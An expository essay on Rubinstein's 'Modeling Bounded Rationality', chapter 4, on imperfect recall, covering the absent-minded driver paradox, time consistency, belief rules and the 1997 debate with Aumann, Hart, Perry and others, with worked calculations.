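# Rubinstein's "Modeling Bounded Rationality" on imperfect recall and the absent-minded driver

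## What does Rubinstein's chapter set out to model?

In economic theory, a rational decision maker works out what is feasible, what is desirable, and which of the feasible options is best. The theory usually leaves out how the decision maker does this. Research on bounded rationality models this process and its limits. Ariel Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) is a short book about how to build such models. Rubinstein, a game theorist at Tel Aviv University, developed it over eight years of lecture courses. He presented an early version at Louvain-la-Neuve in October 1995 and then used it for the first Zeuthen Lectures, at the University of Copenhagen, in December 1996.

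Rubinstein chose "modeling" over "models of" because he is more interested in the tools than in the economic conclusions they yield. At the time, he admitted that he found it hard to name any economic work that dropped the assumption of full rationality and had results as rich as those of the standard models.

In Chapter 4, "Modeling Limited Memory", Rubinstein treats memory as a special kind of knowledge, what a person knows at one date about what he knew at an earlier date. He takes game theorists' standard way of representing someone who forgets and shows that some properties of rational choice, so elementary that authors seldom mention them, can fail when a person forgets. He also doubts whether this representation suits forgetting at all. The chapter has no data on human memory and no theory of how forgetful people behave.

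Most of the chapter's material comes from a 1995 paper by Rubinstein and Michele Piccione, and the section on the model's difficulties draws on a 1991 article by Rubinstein alone. The joint paper appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* as Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, alongside several commentaries on it. Most of the attention went to one example, a driver who cannot tell two highway exits apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that the example "was not the center of our paper", and they answered Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart, Motty Perry, Itzhak Gilboa and others by name. The book includes almost none of this exchange. Its reference list omits the 1997 commentaries, and Rubinstein answers them in a single comment that begins "Some claim" and names nobody.

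### The extensive decision problem

The model is a game with one player, which Rubinstein calls an extensive decision problem. It can be pictured as a tree in which the problem starts at the root, each branch is an action by the decision maker or by chance, and each tip has a payoff. Each point in the tree corresponds to a history, the sequence of actions that leads to it.

The chapter models forgetting with information sets. An information set is a group of decision points. When the decision maker reaches one of them, he can observe which group he is in but not which point he has reached. All the points in a group must offer the same actions, since otherwise he could use the available actions to tell them apart.

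In symbols, a decision problem is a list of five things, Γ = (H, C, ρ, u, I):

- H is a finite set of histories. It contains the empty history ∅ (the root), and whenever it contains a history it also contains every earlier stage of that history. Z stands for the terminal histories, after which nothing more happens, and A(h) for the actions available after a nonterminal history h.
- C is the set of histories after which chance moves. The decision maker moves at all the other nonterminal histories, which form the set D = H − Z − C.
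- ρ gives the decision maker's beliefs about chance. It assigns a positive probability to every action that chance can take at each history in C.
- u assigns a number, the payoff, to each history in Z. The decision maker maximizes the expected value of u.
- I divides D into information sets, with A(h) = A(h′) whenever h and h′ belong to the same one.

If every information set holds just one history, the decision maker always knows exactly where he is, and the problem has perfect information.

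A pure strategy specifies one action for each information set. Rubinstein follows the game theorists' convention that this includes actions at points the strategy itself rules out. He considers it more natural to think of a "plan of action", which covers only the points that can come up.

A decision maker can randomize in two ways. With a mixed strategy, he randomly draws one pure strategy before the problem begins and then follows it. With a behavioral strategy, he assigns a probability to each action at each information set and draws again every time he arrives there. Rubinstein calls a behavioral strategy optimal if no other has a higher expected payoff as judged at the planning stage, before the problem begins. "Planning-optimal" is a more explicit name for the same property.

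### Perfect recall and three ways to lose it

Rubinstein defines forgetting in terms of the decision maker's experience along a history h, which he writes exp(h). This experience is the list of information sets the decision maker has passed through and the action he took at each. In the 1997 article, Piccione and Rubinstein also put the current information set at the end of the list, which makes the examples easier to read.

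A problem has perfect recall if exp(h) = exp(h′) for any two histories h and h′ in the same information set. Otherwise it has imperfect recall. If the decision maker cannot tell two points apart now but had different experiences on the way to them, he has forgotten something he once knew. Never having known something does not count as imperfect recall. For example, if chance tosses a coin out of his sight, the two points after the toss share an information set, but his experience is the same at both, so he has forgotten nothing.

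Most of the chapter discusses three examples. The book and the article number them differently, so naming them by content is safer.

In one of Rubinstein's examples, chance moves left or right, and the decision maker sees which. He can stop at once or continue to a second date, when he must choose L or R but no longer remembers what chance did. Rubinstein describes someone advising him at the first date on what to do at the second, and he forgets what the advice was. The book gives the payoffs in a figure, but Halpern and Pass (2022) set out the same problem in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, where they call it the "match-nature" game. Each chance move has probability 1/2, and stopping gives a payoff of 2. If chance went left, L gives 3 and R gives −6. If chance went right, L gives −2 and R gives 4.

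Someone with a good memory would always continue and then match chance's move, for an average of (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. The forgetful decision maker has to make the same later choice in both cases. His best strategy is to stop after left, continue after right, and then choose R, which gives (2 + 4)/2 = 3. If d₁ is the information set after left, d₂ the one after right, and d₃ the later one, then his experience is (d₁, continue, d₃) at one point in d₃ and (d₂, continue, d₃) at the other. Recall is imperfect because these lists differ.

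The example also shows that the definition of recall leaves out what the decision maker can deduce from his strategy. Under the best strategy, he reaches d₃ only if chance went right, so if he remembers his strategy, he can deduce what he has forgotten. Rubinstein keeps such deductions separate from the knowledge that the information sets represent, and he defines recall by the information sets alone. This separation is hard to maintain if the decision maker may also revise his strategy along the way. Halpern and Pass point out that an agent who always knows his current strategy and can switch to another could act differently at the two points in d₃. The information set would then not accurately represent what he knows.

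**The password.** The decision maker chooses a password, L or R, and later has to repeat it. The payoff is 1 for repeating L, 2 for repeating R, and 0 for a mismatch. At the second step he knows that he chose a password but not which one. His experience at that step is (d₁, L, d₂) or (d₁, R, d₂), where d₁ is now the first choice and d₂ the second. He has forgotten his own action, whereas in the advice problem he forgets a fact about the world.

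If the decision maker settles on R for both steps, forgetting does him no harm, but it does restrict how he can randomize. Suppose he wants to use each password half the time and never make a mismatch. He can do this with a mixed strategy, by tossing a coin beforehand and following either "L both times" or "R both times", but not with a behavioral strategy. Let a be the probability of L at the first step and b the probability of L at the second. The sequence L-then-R has probability a(1 − b), which is zero only if a = 0 or b = 1. If a = 0 he never plays L twice, and if b = 1 he never plays R twice. Rubinstein argues that the mixed strategy implicitly assumes some memory, because the decision maker forgets his password but still remembers how the coin fell.

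Harold Kuhn published a theorem in 1953 showing that, with perfect recall, mixed and behavioral strategies produce the same distributions over outcomes. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, extended this result to continuous ranges of actions and proved the converse, that the equivalence holds only with perfect recall.

**The absent-minded driver.** A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. He has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a bad neighborhood and has a payoff of 0. If he takes neither exit, his payoff is 1. In the book, he then has to go a very long way before he can turn back, while in the article he spends the night at a motel. The two exits look the same to him, and he knows as he plans that he won't remember whether he has already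 passed one.

The absent-minded driver has a single information set, d₁, which contains the empty history, at the first exit, and the history "continue", at the second. His experience is (d₁) at the first exit and (d₁, continue, d₁) at the second.

### Why the driver is a special case

In the advice and password problems, the decision maker confuses points on different branches, so at most one of them occurs in any run. The driver confuses two intersections, and he reaches both on the same trip if he keeps going. Rubinstein calls it absent-mindedness when an information set contains both a history and an earlier stage of that history.

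A pure strategy therefore gives the driver one instruction for d₁, which he carries out at every visit. He either leaves at the first exit or never leaves, so no pure strategy gets him home, even though only his own choices determine where he ends up. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p), since he must continue once and then exit. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point that expected payoff is a polynomial in the strategy's probabilities, and that absent-mindedness raises the degree in which the probabilities at a single information set appear. A planning-optimal strategy may then have to be random.

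The driver's beliefs about which exit he has reached also depend on his strategy. If he is sure to leave at the first opportunity, any exit he reaches must be the first one, but if he always continues, it could be either. As a result, a plan that was best when he made it in the bar can look wrong once he reaches an exit.

Kuhn's original formulation of extensive games excluded such a driver. According to Heymann and colleagues, Kuhn required that no two moves in an information set lie on the same play. Piccione and Rubinstein deliberately drop this restriction and note that some authors keep it. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026), a study of the value of information, still assumes throughout that players are not absent-minded.

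Later work has made the difference between the three examples more precise. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, cite a result by Klaus Ritzberger that splits perfect recall into three independent conditions: (1) players never forget what they did, (2) they never forget what they knew, and (3) past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them. The password problem violates the first condition, the advice problem violates the second, and the absent-minded driver problem violates the third, because d₁ comes after itself.

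In one sense, the advice and password problems are also closer to each other than either is to the driver's. In *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) proved that any game without absent-mindedness has an equivalent version, which may be exponentially larger, in which players forget only their own past actions, as in the password problem. Their proof does not extend to absent-minded players.

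### Who is doing the forgetting?

In the more common of Rubinstein's two readings of imperfect recall, a single person with a limited memory has to act several times. Piccione and Rubinstein add that his problem need not be memory in the strict sense. A driver may picture every intersection perfectly and still fail to work out that he is now at the 17th exit. They also assume that he has no outside device for keeping track, such as a note on the dashboard.

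The other reading, which goes back to a 1957 paper by John Isbell, treats the decision maker as an organization. Its agents want the same thing but act at different times, and each may not learn what the previous one knew. Both readings remain in use. Tewolde and colleagues apply the model to teams that cannot communicate freely and to AI systems designed to forget, such as one that screens blood donors and then deletes the health records of rejected donors.

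The organizational reading suits the driver less well. In a later chapter, Rubinstein discusses the economists' model of a team, in which agents share payoffs but not information. Each agent moves only once, and all move at the same time, so such a team cannot be absent-minded.

Even where the reading fits, it leaves open whether someone who forgets information can still remember the conclusion drawn from it. In their reply to the commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein retell the advice problem as a battlefield story. One officer can see the enemy, and another, who cannot, commands the artillery. The first officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position but still able to send word on whether to open fire. Similarly, a person might be unable to memorize a long situation report but easily remember its conclusion. The tree is the same whether or not such an order can get through, but the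 best way to act may differ.

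## Why does the driver's best plan look wrong at the intersection?

If the driver cannot randomize, his best plan in the bar is always to continue, since that gets him 1 and always leaving gets him 0. This plan takes him past both exits, so when he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now would get him 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, an average of 2, while continuing would still get him 1. Leaving therefore seems better than the plan he rightly chose in the bar.

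He can't comfortably settle on leaving either. If he infers that he would also have left at the first exit, he must be at that exit now, where he should continue. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this reasoning is circular.

*Modeling Bounded Rationality* describes a conflict between two principles. One is that a person who has chosen an optimal plan has no reason to change it unless he gets new information or his tastes change. The other is that a person should do whatever has the highest expected payoff, given what he believes at that moment. With perfect recall, the two principles never conflict.

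Economists are familiar with people who abandon their plans, usually after something has changed. A dieter's tastes may change once dinner is on the table, or an investor may hear news. The driver's preferences stay the same, and the only thing that happens after he leaves the bar is that he reaches an exit, as he knew he would.

In their reply to the commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein say that the paradox is strongest in this version. They see no reason why a definition of rational behavior should require the options to include randomizing devices.

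### Letting the driver randomize

A driver who can randomize at every exit does better. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and passes both exits with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin already gives him an expected payoff of 1.25. The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3, where the slope of the payoff, 4 − 6p, is zero.

Randomizing can be strictly better than every pure strategy only in problems with absent-mindedness. Rubinstein states this result as Proposition 4.2 and credits it to Isbell. Without absent-mindedness, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at each information set. The decision maker can therefore put all the probability at one information set on the action that contributes most, without lowering the expected payoff, and then do the same at the next until the strategy is pure.

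Proposition 4.3 shows that for any tree with absent-mindedness, there are payoffs that make some behavioral strategy strictly better than every pure one. To prove it, Piccione and Rubinstein pick an ending that, like the driver's home, requires different actions on two visits to the same information set. They give it a payoff of 1 and every other ending 0. No pure strategy can reach that ending, but any behavioral strategy that gives every action a positive probability sometimes will.

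Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict, though. Over many trips, the driver visits the first exit every time and the second on a share p of the trips. The first exit accounts for one in every 1 + p visits, so his consistent belief that he is there is 1/(1 + p), or 0.6 when p = 2/3.

Now let him replace his plan with a new probability of continuing, q, which will apply at this exit and at any later one. If he is at the first exit, the whole trip is still ahead of him and is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, he gets 4 by leaving and 1 by continuing, which is worth 4 − 3q on average. The value of the new plan as he sees it is

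0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q).

At the intersection, the driver's original plan, q = 2/3, has an expected payoff of 1.6. The best choice there is q = 1/3, with an expected payoff of 1.8, so he is tempted to switch. But a driver who uses q = 1/3 at every exit from the start expects only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, the same as if he never left the highway.

The calculation goes wrong because the belief of 0.6 is correct only if he continues with probability 2/3 at the first exit. If he accepts this argument now, he would also have accepted it there, and would then have reached the second exit less often.

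An exercise at the end of Rubinstein's chapter helps show when the calculation would be right. The driver's employer gives him instructions and then falls asleep in the car. At each exit there is a small chance that the employer wakes up, not knowing where they are, and can change the instructions, but this can happen only once. If he wakes up, the car almost certainly got there under the original instructions. He is therefore right to believe that the probability of being at the first exit is very nearly 0.6, and right to change the probability of continuing to 1/3. The driver is awake at every exit, so he can't reason this way.

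### Plans that survive reassessment

Rubinstein calls a strategy time-consistent if the decision maker, with beliefs consistent with it, would not want to replace it at any information set he reaches. A replacement can change what he does now and everything he does later. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a very strong test and note that it assumes he can commit to the new plan. If he knows he may revise that plan again at the next exit, he would be naive to expect to keep to it.

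If the driver believes with probability α that he is at the first exit, his best new plan is to continue with probability q = (7α − 3)/(6α), or zero if that is negative. This equals the original plan's 2/3 only when α = 1, so he would keep that plan only if he were sure that he hadn't passed an exit yet. Rubinstein finds this belief unreasonable for someone who continues two-thirds of the time.

Substituting α = 1/(1 + p) gives a best new plan of q = (4 − 3p)/6, which matches the old plan only when p = 4/9. This is the only time-consistent strategy. At the planning stage it is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the driver could get with a fair coin, so the optimal strategy is not time-consistent.

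In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein describe another version of the test, in which a computer program works out the rational strategy at each exit and asks the driver to confirm it or replace it with some fixed probability of continuing. One would expect a rational driver to confirm the strategy whatever the alternative is. But if the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3, and he assumes that he confirmed at any earlier exit, some alternatives will look better to him. The time-consistent strategy is the only one he will always confirm (the reply gives it as continuing with probability 5/9, but that is the probability of leaving). They add that it is easy to find a test that this strategy fails.

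The conflict can also arise when the best plan isn't random. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the best behavioral strategy is a pure one with a payoff of 1. Once the decision maker reaches the information set he visits twice, he expects a payoff of 1.5 from a different strategy.

Forgetting can make optimality and time consistency differ even without absent-mindedness. Proposition 4.1 rules this out when there is no absent-mindedness and, whenever two histories in the same information set diverged at a chance move, the decision maker has passed through the same information sets along both. A strategy is then optimal if and only if it is time-consistent. The password problem has neither absent-mindedness nor chance moves, so it meets these conditions. Using L twice is not time-consistent there, because at the first step the decision maker can switch both choices to R.

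The forgotten-advice example does not meet them, since the decision maker sees which way chance moved and then forgets it. His best plan, worth 3, has him stop after left. But when he sees that chance went left, he would rather continue and choose L, which gives him 3 instead of the 2 he gets by stopping. Li and Wang (2015) calculate in *From rules to runs* that he averages 3.5 if he makes this change after left and keeps to his plan after right. He does better if he waits to see chance's move before choosing between L and R, and he does better with no planning stage than with a binding one. With perfect recall, the timing of the decision makes no difference.

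This gain depends on his remembering the switch, which would tell him which way chance went. Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, says the modeler should state whether a player can switch strategies and whether he keeps track of the current one. He argues that no time inconsistency remains, whatever the modeler specifies. Li and Wang blame the use of information sets to represent both what the rules of the game tell a player and what he is actually unsure of while playing. The driver's case raises the same issue, because if he switches plans at the first exit and remembers this at the next one, he knows where he is.

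Rubinstein also gives an example of a bad strategy that is time-consistent. The decision maker has two opportunities to stop, at two different information sets, and chance determines which he reaches first. He can tell them apart but doesn't know whether he has already been through the other one. If he always continues, his consistent belief at either is that it is equally likely to be his first or second opportunity. The best strategy is to stop at both, so that he always stops at the first one he reaches. But if he expects to continue at both, continuing is optimal at each.

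Stopping at the second opportunity must on average be worse than never stopping, and the driver can't rule out that he is at the second one. He can change what he does now and later, but not what he did earlier. Rubinstein describes this as a "bad equilibrium" in the decision maker's mind. Someone with a planning stage would avoid it, so planning helps here, although it hurts in the forgotten-advice example.

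### Do the driver's beliefs cause the conflict?

Consistent beliefs are based on the expected number of visits to each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule they call Z-consistency, which divides the planning-stage probability of each complete trip equally among that trip's visits to the information set. Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit to decide whether to leave. Half of his trips end at the first exit, and the other half include one visit to each exit. Under Z-consistency, the probability that he is at the first exit is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, whereas the consistent belief is 2/3.

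*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) uses different names for these rules and explains how they differ. Both rules give more weight to a more probable trip, but only the consistent rule also gives more weight to a trip that passes through the information set more often.

The driver's best plan still looks wrong at the intersection if he forms his beliefs by Z-consistency instead. If he uses p = 2/3, his Z-consistent belief that he is at the first exit is 1 − p/2 = 2/3, and the best new plan is q = 5/12. The strategy that survives reassessment is now p = 1/2 instead of 4/9. In the version without randomization, both rules give a belief of 1/2 that he is at the first exit, so the result doesn't change.

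Piccione and Rubinstein say they have no firm view on which rule is right, but they show that Z-consistency can lead a decision maker to accept bets that lose money on average. In their example, chance moves left or right with equal probability. The decision maker visits the information set once if chance goes left and twice if it goes right. The Z-consistent belief that chance went left is 1/2, while the consistent belief is 1/3. At every visit, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if chance went left and costs him $1 if it went right. With a belief of 1/2, he expects to gain 5 cents each time, so he always accepts. But if chance went right he accepts twice, so overall he has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2. With a belief of 1/3, he would have refused the bet.

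In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) identify this example as an early version of the Sleeping Beauty problem.

### Why is the trip worth more at an exit?

The driver's beliefs also lead him to value the same plan differently in the bar and at an exit, even if he never considers changing it. In the bar, he values the planning-optimal strategy at 4/3. At an exit, he values it at 1.6, although he was certain to reach an exit. He would therefore consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while in the bar, but refuse it at an exit.

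Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, argue that the value of a game to someone in the middle of it isn't well defined here without further assumptions. They compare two ways of assigning probabilities to pairs of a complete trip and a point along it. One counts visits, so trips that reach both exits get double weight. These are the trips that end at home or at the motel, so the average payoff rises to 1.6. The other divides each trip's probability among its visits, as Z-consistency does, and the value stays at 4/3.

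This can be reconciled with Piccione and Rubinstein's finding that Z-consistency doesn't help, because they use the rule only for the driver's location and then work out the rest of the trip from his coin. To keep the value at 4/3, Grove and Halpern's method has to apply to the ending as well. A third of all trips end at the first exit, and the probability of being at that exit is 2/3. A driver who knew he was there would then have to expect to leave with probability (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, even though his coin makes him leave only a third of the time. That seems to me a serious drawback of keeping the value constant.

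Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept the higher value and explain it with the example of a passenger who makes no decisions about the route. The car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each exit, and the passenger can't tell the exits apart. At the start and at each exit, he can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of this is 1/4, so he expects to lose $5. At an exit, he believes with probability 2/3 that it is the first and 1/3 that it is the second, so the chance rises to (2/3)(1/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/3 and he expects to gain $3.33.

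Since he knows he will buy at the first exit, why not buy at the start? Their answer is that he can't decide to buy only at the first exit, because if he buys at exits, he buys at every exit he passes. Half the time he loses $30, a quarter of the time he loses $60, and a quarter of the time he wins $200 after spending a total of $60 on two tickets. On average he gains $5. The ticket is a bad deal at the first exit and a good one at the second, and buying at both is a good deal overall. Buying at the start is like buying at the first exit while knowing it is the first, so it is a bad deal.

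Aumann and colleagues also give an example without absent-mindedness, in which the probability is sure to rise from 1/3 to 1/2, so this happens with imperfect recall more generally. They see no inconsistency in either case.

I find this convincing for tickets, because a ticket doesn't affect where the car goes. The passenger passes 1.5 exits on average and gains $3.33 at each, which gives the correct total of $5. The driver's choices do affect how many exits he reaches, so he can go wrong by relying on the value at an exit. Suppose someone offers him 1.5 at every exit to end the trip. Always accepting gives him 1.5, which is more than the 4/3 he gets by always refusing. But a driver who is used to refusing values the rest of the trip at 1.6, so he refuses again. Aumann and colleagues treat the driver's choice of route as a separate question, which they answer by letting him control only his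 present action.

### Can a bookmaker exploit the driver?

Milano and Perea reject the assumption that the driver learns nothing at an exit. They divide the trip into two periods and combine these with its three possible endings, which gives six possibilities. When he sees an exit, he can rule out the possibility that it is already the second period and he is in the bad neighborhood. If each period was equally likely beforehand, which they justify by symmetry, Bayesian updating gives a probability of 1/(1 + p) that he is at the first exit, the same as the consistent belief. One might object that the driver knows what time it is when he is in the bar, so it's unclear when he held the belief that he is updating.

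They then choose p to maximize the driver's expected payoff at an exit, which is 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p). The maximum is at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.28 at the planning stage. This p differs from the time-consistent 4/9 because the driver's beliefs here change with the p he is considering, whereas Rubinstein's test keeps them fixed at those of the old plan.

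Milano and Perea's main argument for this solution uses a Dutch strategy, a set of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together lose him money whatever happens. A bookmaker offers the driver one bet before he leaves and another at every exit. Both are on whether he will reach a "safe harbour", meaning home or the motel. If he does, he has taken the second bet twice. They prove that the driver is immune to a guaranteed loss from such bets if and only if his odds of reaching safety double when he sees an exit.

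For example, a driver with p = 2/3 starts with a 2/3 chance of reaching safety. Suppose he still puts that chance at 2/3 when he is at an exit, as he would under the Grove and Halpern method that keeps the trip's value at 4/3. Before he leaves, he accepts a bet that wins him $19 if he reaches safety and loses him $22 otherwise. At each exit, he accepts another that loses him $10 if he reaches safety and wins him $21 otherwise. If he reaches safety, he wins $19 and loses $10 at each of two exits, so he is down $1. If he doesn't, he loses $22 and wins $21, so he is again down $1. With consistent beliefs, he would put his chance of reaching safety at 0.8 when at an exit, and he would turn down the second bet.

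This is a good argument for consistent beliefs, but Milano and Perea also claim that only their solution protects the driver from a sure loss. Their theorem doesn't support that claim, because the bets constrain what he believes at an exit, not how often he continues. A driver who keeps to p = 2/3 and has consistent beliefs goes from odds of 2 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1, as the theorem requires. Consistent beliefs also satisfy the theorem for any other p strictly between 0 and 1.

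Their argument also treats accepting a bet differently from choosing p. When he considers a bet, he looks only at what he gains from accepting it now, because he has no immediate control over what he does at the other exit, but when he chooses p, he assumes that the same p applies at both exits.

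## Does the conflict vanish if the driver controls only his present choice?

The driver who wants to switch from p = 2/3 to 1/3 at an exit assumes that the new probability will also apply at any later exit. Suppose instead that he can change only what he does now, and will go back to 2/3 if he comes to another exit. Let q be his probability of continuing this once. If he is at the first exit, he expects 2q, because reaching the second exit with the old plan is worth 2. If he is at the second, he expects 4 − 3q, as before. With his consistent belief of 0.6 that he is at the first exit, the average is

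0.6(2q) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6,

whatever q is. Nothing he does now can improve on his plan. Switching to 1/3 at both exits seemed to be worth 1.8, and the extra 0.2 came entirely from the change he expected to make at the second exit after making it at the first.

### From one self to several

The economist Robert Strotz suggested in 1956 that someone who can't bind himself to a plan is like a group of people. Each "self" makes the decision at one moment and takes the other selves' decisions as given. A plan is stable if it is an equilibrium, meaning that no self would gain by departing from it alone. Rubinstein turns a decision problem into a game of this kind by assigning each information set to a separate player and giving every player the decision maker's payoffs.

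With perfect recall, it makes no difference whether one analyzes the person as a whole or as a group. If he can improve on a plan, then at some information set, perhaps one the plan never reaches, he would gain by changing only his action there. Game theorists call this the one-deviation property.

It fails when people forget. In the password problem, a self who expects the other to use L can only lower the payoff by using R, since a mismatch pays 0. Using L twice is therefore an equilibrium, although using R twice is also one and pays more. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) has a similar example in which the inferior choice remains an equilibrium however large the better payoff is.

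The driver has only one information set, so this method gives him only one self, who controls every visit. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the optimal plan still fails, and that only the time-consistent strategy, continuing with probability 4/9, passes. They therefore modify the approach by giving each visit its own self. When the driver decides at one exit, he assumes his "twin-self" at the other exit will follow the original plan, whatever he does at this one.

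To state this exactly, let b be a strategy and X an information set that the decision maker reaches with positive probability under b. Let μ(h) be his consistent belief that he is at point h in X. If he takes action a this once and otherwise follows b, he expects

V(a) = Σ_{h∈X} μ(h) Σ_{z∈Z} p(z | (h, a), b) u(z),

where p(z | (h, a), b) is the probability of ending at z after taking a at h. The strategy is modified multiselves-consistent if, at every such X, no action has a higher V than an action that b uses there.

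The driver's plan is to continue with probability p, so he believes with probability 1/(1 + p) that he is at the first exit and with probability p/(1 + p) that he is at the second. Leaving gets him 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, which is worth

4p/(1 + p).

If he continues from the first exit, his twin-self gets him an average of 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth

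[(4 − 3p) + p]/(1 + p) = (4 − 2p)/(1 + p).

Leaving and continuing are worth the same only at p = 2/3, where both are worth 1.6. At the time-consistent p = 4/9, leaving is worth about 1.23 and continuing about 2.15. The driver would then rather continue for certain, so that strategy fails the new test.

At p = 2/3, though, he is indifferent. Any other probability would do as well at this exit, so he has no reason either to depart from his plan or to keep to it. If he chose to leave at both exits, he would get 0.

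### Why every optimal plan passes

Rubinstein's Proposition 4.4 states that an optimal behavioral strategy is modified multiselves-consistent in every decision problem. One can see why from the difference between continuing and leaving at an exit:

(4 − 2p)/(1 + p) − 4p/(1 + p) = (4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

The numerator of this fraction is the slope of 4p − 3p², the plan's value as calculated in the bar. The denominator is the number of exits the driver expects to reach on a trip.

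If he raises p very slightly in the bar, the effect on his expected payoff is the sum of the effects of raising it at each exit separately. He always reaches the first exit, where continuing instead of leaving gains him 4 − 3p. He reaches the second with probability p, and continuing there loses him 3. The total is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p. At an exit, he considers the same gain and loss, but weights them by his beliefs, 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p), instead of by 1 and p. Dividing both weights by 1 + p doesn't change the sign of the total. So if changing p at one visit looks profitable at an exit, a small change in the same direction at every exit would have looked profitable in the bar, and the plan wasn't optimal.

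The general proof works the same way. Piccione and Rubinstein take an action that the strategy uses and another that would do better at a single visit. They then move a small amount of probability from the first to the second throughout the information set and show that the planning-stage payoff rises.

The result depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. Suppose he uses Z-consistency, which divides each trip's probability equally among its visits. When p = 2/3, he believes with probability 2/3 that he is at the first exit. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he would depart from the optimal plan. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board also constructs a counterexample by dropping the requirement that information sets divide the decision points into separate groups.

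Where the result holds, it can simplify the analysis. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) has a similar result for a negotiator who can't keep track of time. The acceptance probability that is best when chosen in advance is also best when the offer arrives, so one can find the equilibria without specifying her beliefs about the date.

The converse of Proposition 4.4 is false, because a slope of zero can mark the bottom of a curve as well as the top. Suppose the driver's payoffs were 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 for taking neither. His plan would be worth (1 − p) + 2p², which is lowest at p = 1/4. With that plan, he believes with probability 0.8 that he is at the first exit. Leaving is worth 0.8 and continuing is worth 0.8(0.5) + 0.2(2) = 0.8, so the plan passes the test even though it is the worst one available to him.

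In the password problem, a strategy can pass because improving on it requires two changes at once. Two examples are using L twice and choosing L with probability 2/3 at each step. The second makes both passwords equally good at either step, and its expected payoff is only 2/3. This does not happen in the original driver's problem, because the expected payoff, 4p − 3p², has a single peak and p = 2/3 is the only strategy that passes.

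### Aumann, Hart and Perry's case

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue that the driver's considerations in the bar differ from those at an exit, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. They call the example "provocative and worth having" but Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis of it "questionable". Their earlier abstract (1996) called the analysis "unsound".

Their argument rests on two observations. When the driver is at one exit, he can determine what he does there but not what he does at the other exit. He also knows that whatever reasoning applies at one exit applies equally at the other.

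Aumann and colleagues apply the second observation only after the driver has worked out his best choice. He first takes some probability p as given at the other exit and forms his beliefs from it. He then works out what is best at this exit, and finally requires the answer to be the same at both. As Battigalli (1997) explains their position in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, the two choices must match in equilibrium, but a driver who considers a deviation holds his twin-self's choice fixed rather than expecting it to change with his own. Aumann and colleagues call a strategy that meets these conditions "action-optimal". The test is the same as modified multiselves consistency, and Tewolde and colleagues use it under the name "causal decision theory equilibrium".

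This is how game theorists normally treat a deviation. Even if two players in a symmetric game reason identically, each still asks what he would gain by deviating alone. If one accepts that the driver can't choose for the second exit while he is at the first, the method also shows where the argument for switching to 1/3 goes wrong.

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues conclude that, in practice, "one should do what one planned to do". A later philosophical article, *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), reaches a similar conclusion through a somewhat different analysis. The driver does evaluate his strategy differently at an exit, but the article concludes that this only appears to give him a reason to abandon it.

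Their solution works only if the driver can toss a coin. Without one, always continuing fails the test because leaving still looks better at an exit. Always leaving also fails, because the driver must then be at the first exit, where continuing would get him 4 if his twin-self leaves at the second. An online post, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, lists this need for a coin as one of the disadvantages of action-optimality. Piccione and Rubinstein reject the suggestion by Aumann and colleagues that the case without a coin isn't particularly interesting.

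### Other answers in the 1997 debate

Piccione and Rubinstein sort the commentaries by whether there is a planning stage and whether the decision maker can control what he does on later occasions. Aumann and colleagues assume that there is a planning stage and that the driver at an exit controls only his present action.

Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, omits the planning stage. He argues that one can and should formulate decision problems so that no information set contains two points on the same path. He models the driver as two agents, each equally likely to face the first exit and each taking the other's behavior as given. This game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which both continue with probability 2/3. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, considers this essentially the same as the argument of Aumann and colleagues.

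Gilboa's game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. They get home if the agent who continues comes first and end up in the bad neighborhood if he comes second. The average payoff is 2, which is more than the driver can expect from any strategy. Piccione and Rubinstein point to this payoff and doubt that the game matches either the physical situation or the way anyone would think about it. The game does seem to give the driver knowledge he lacks, since each agent must know which one he is to follow his own instructions.

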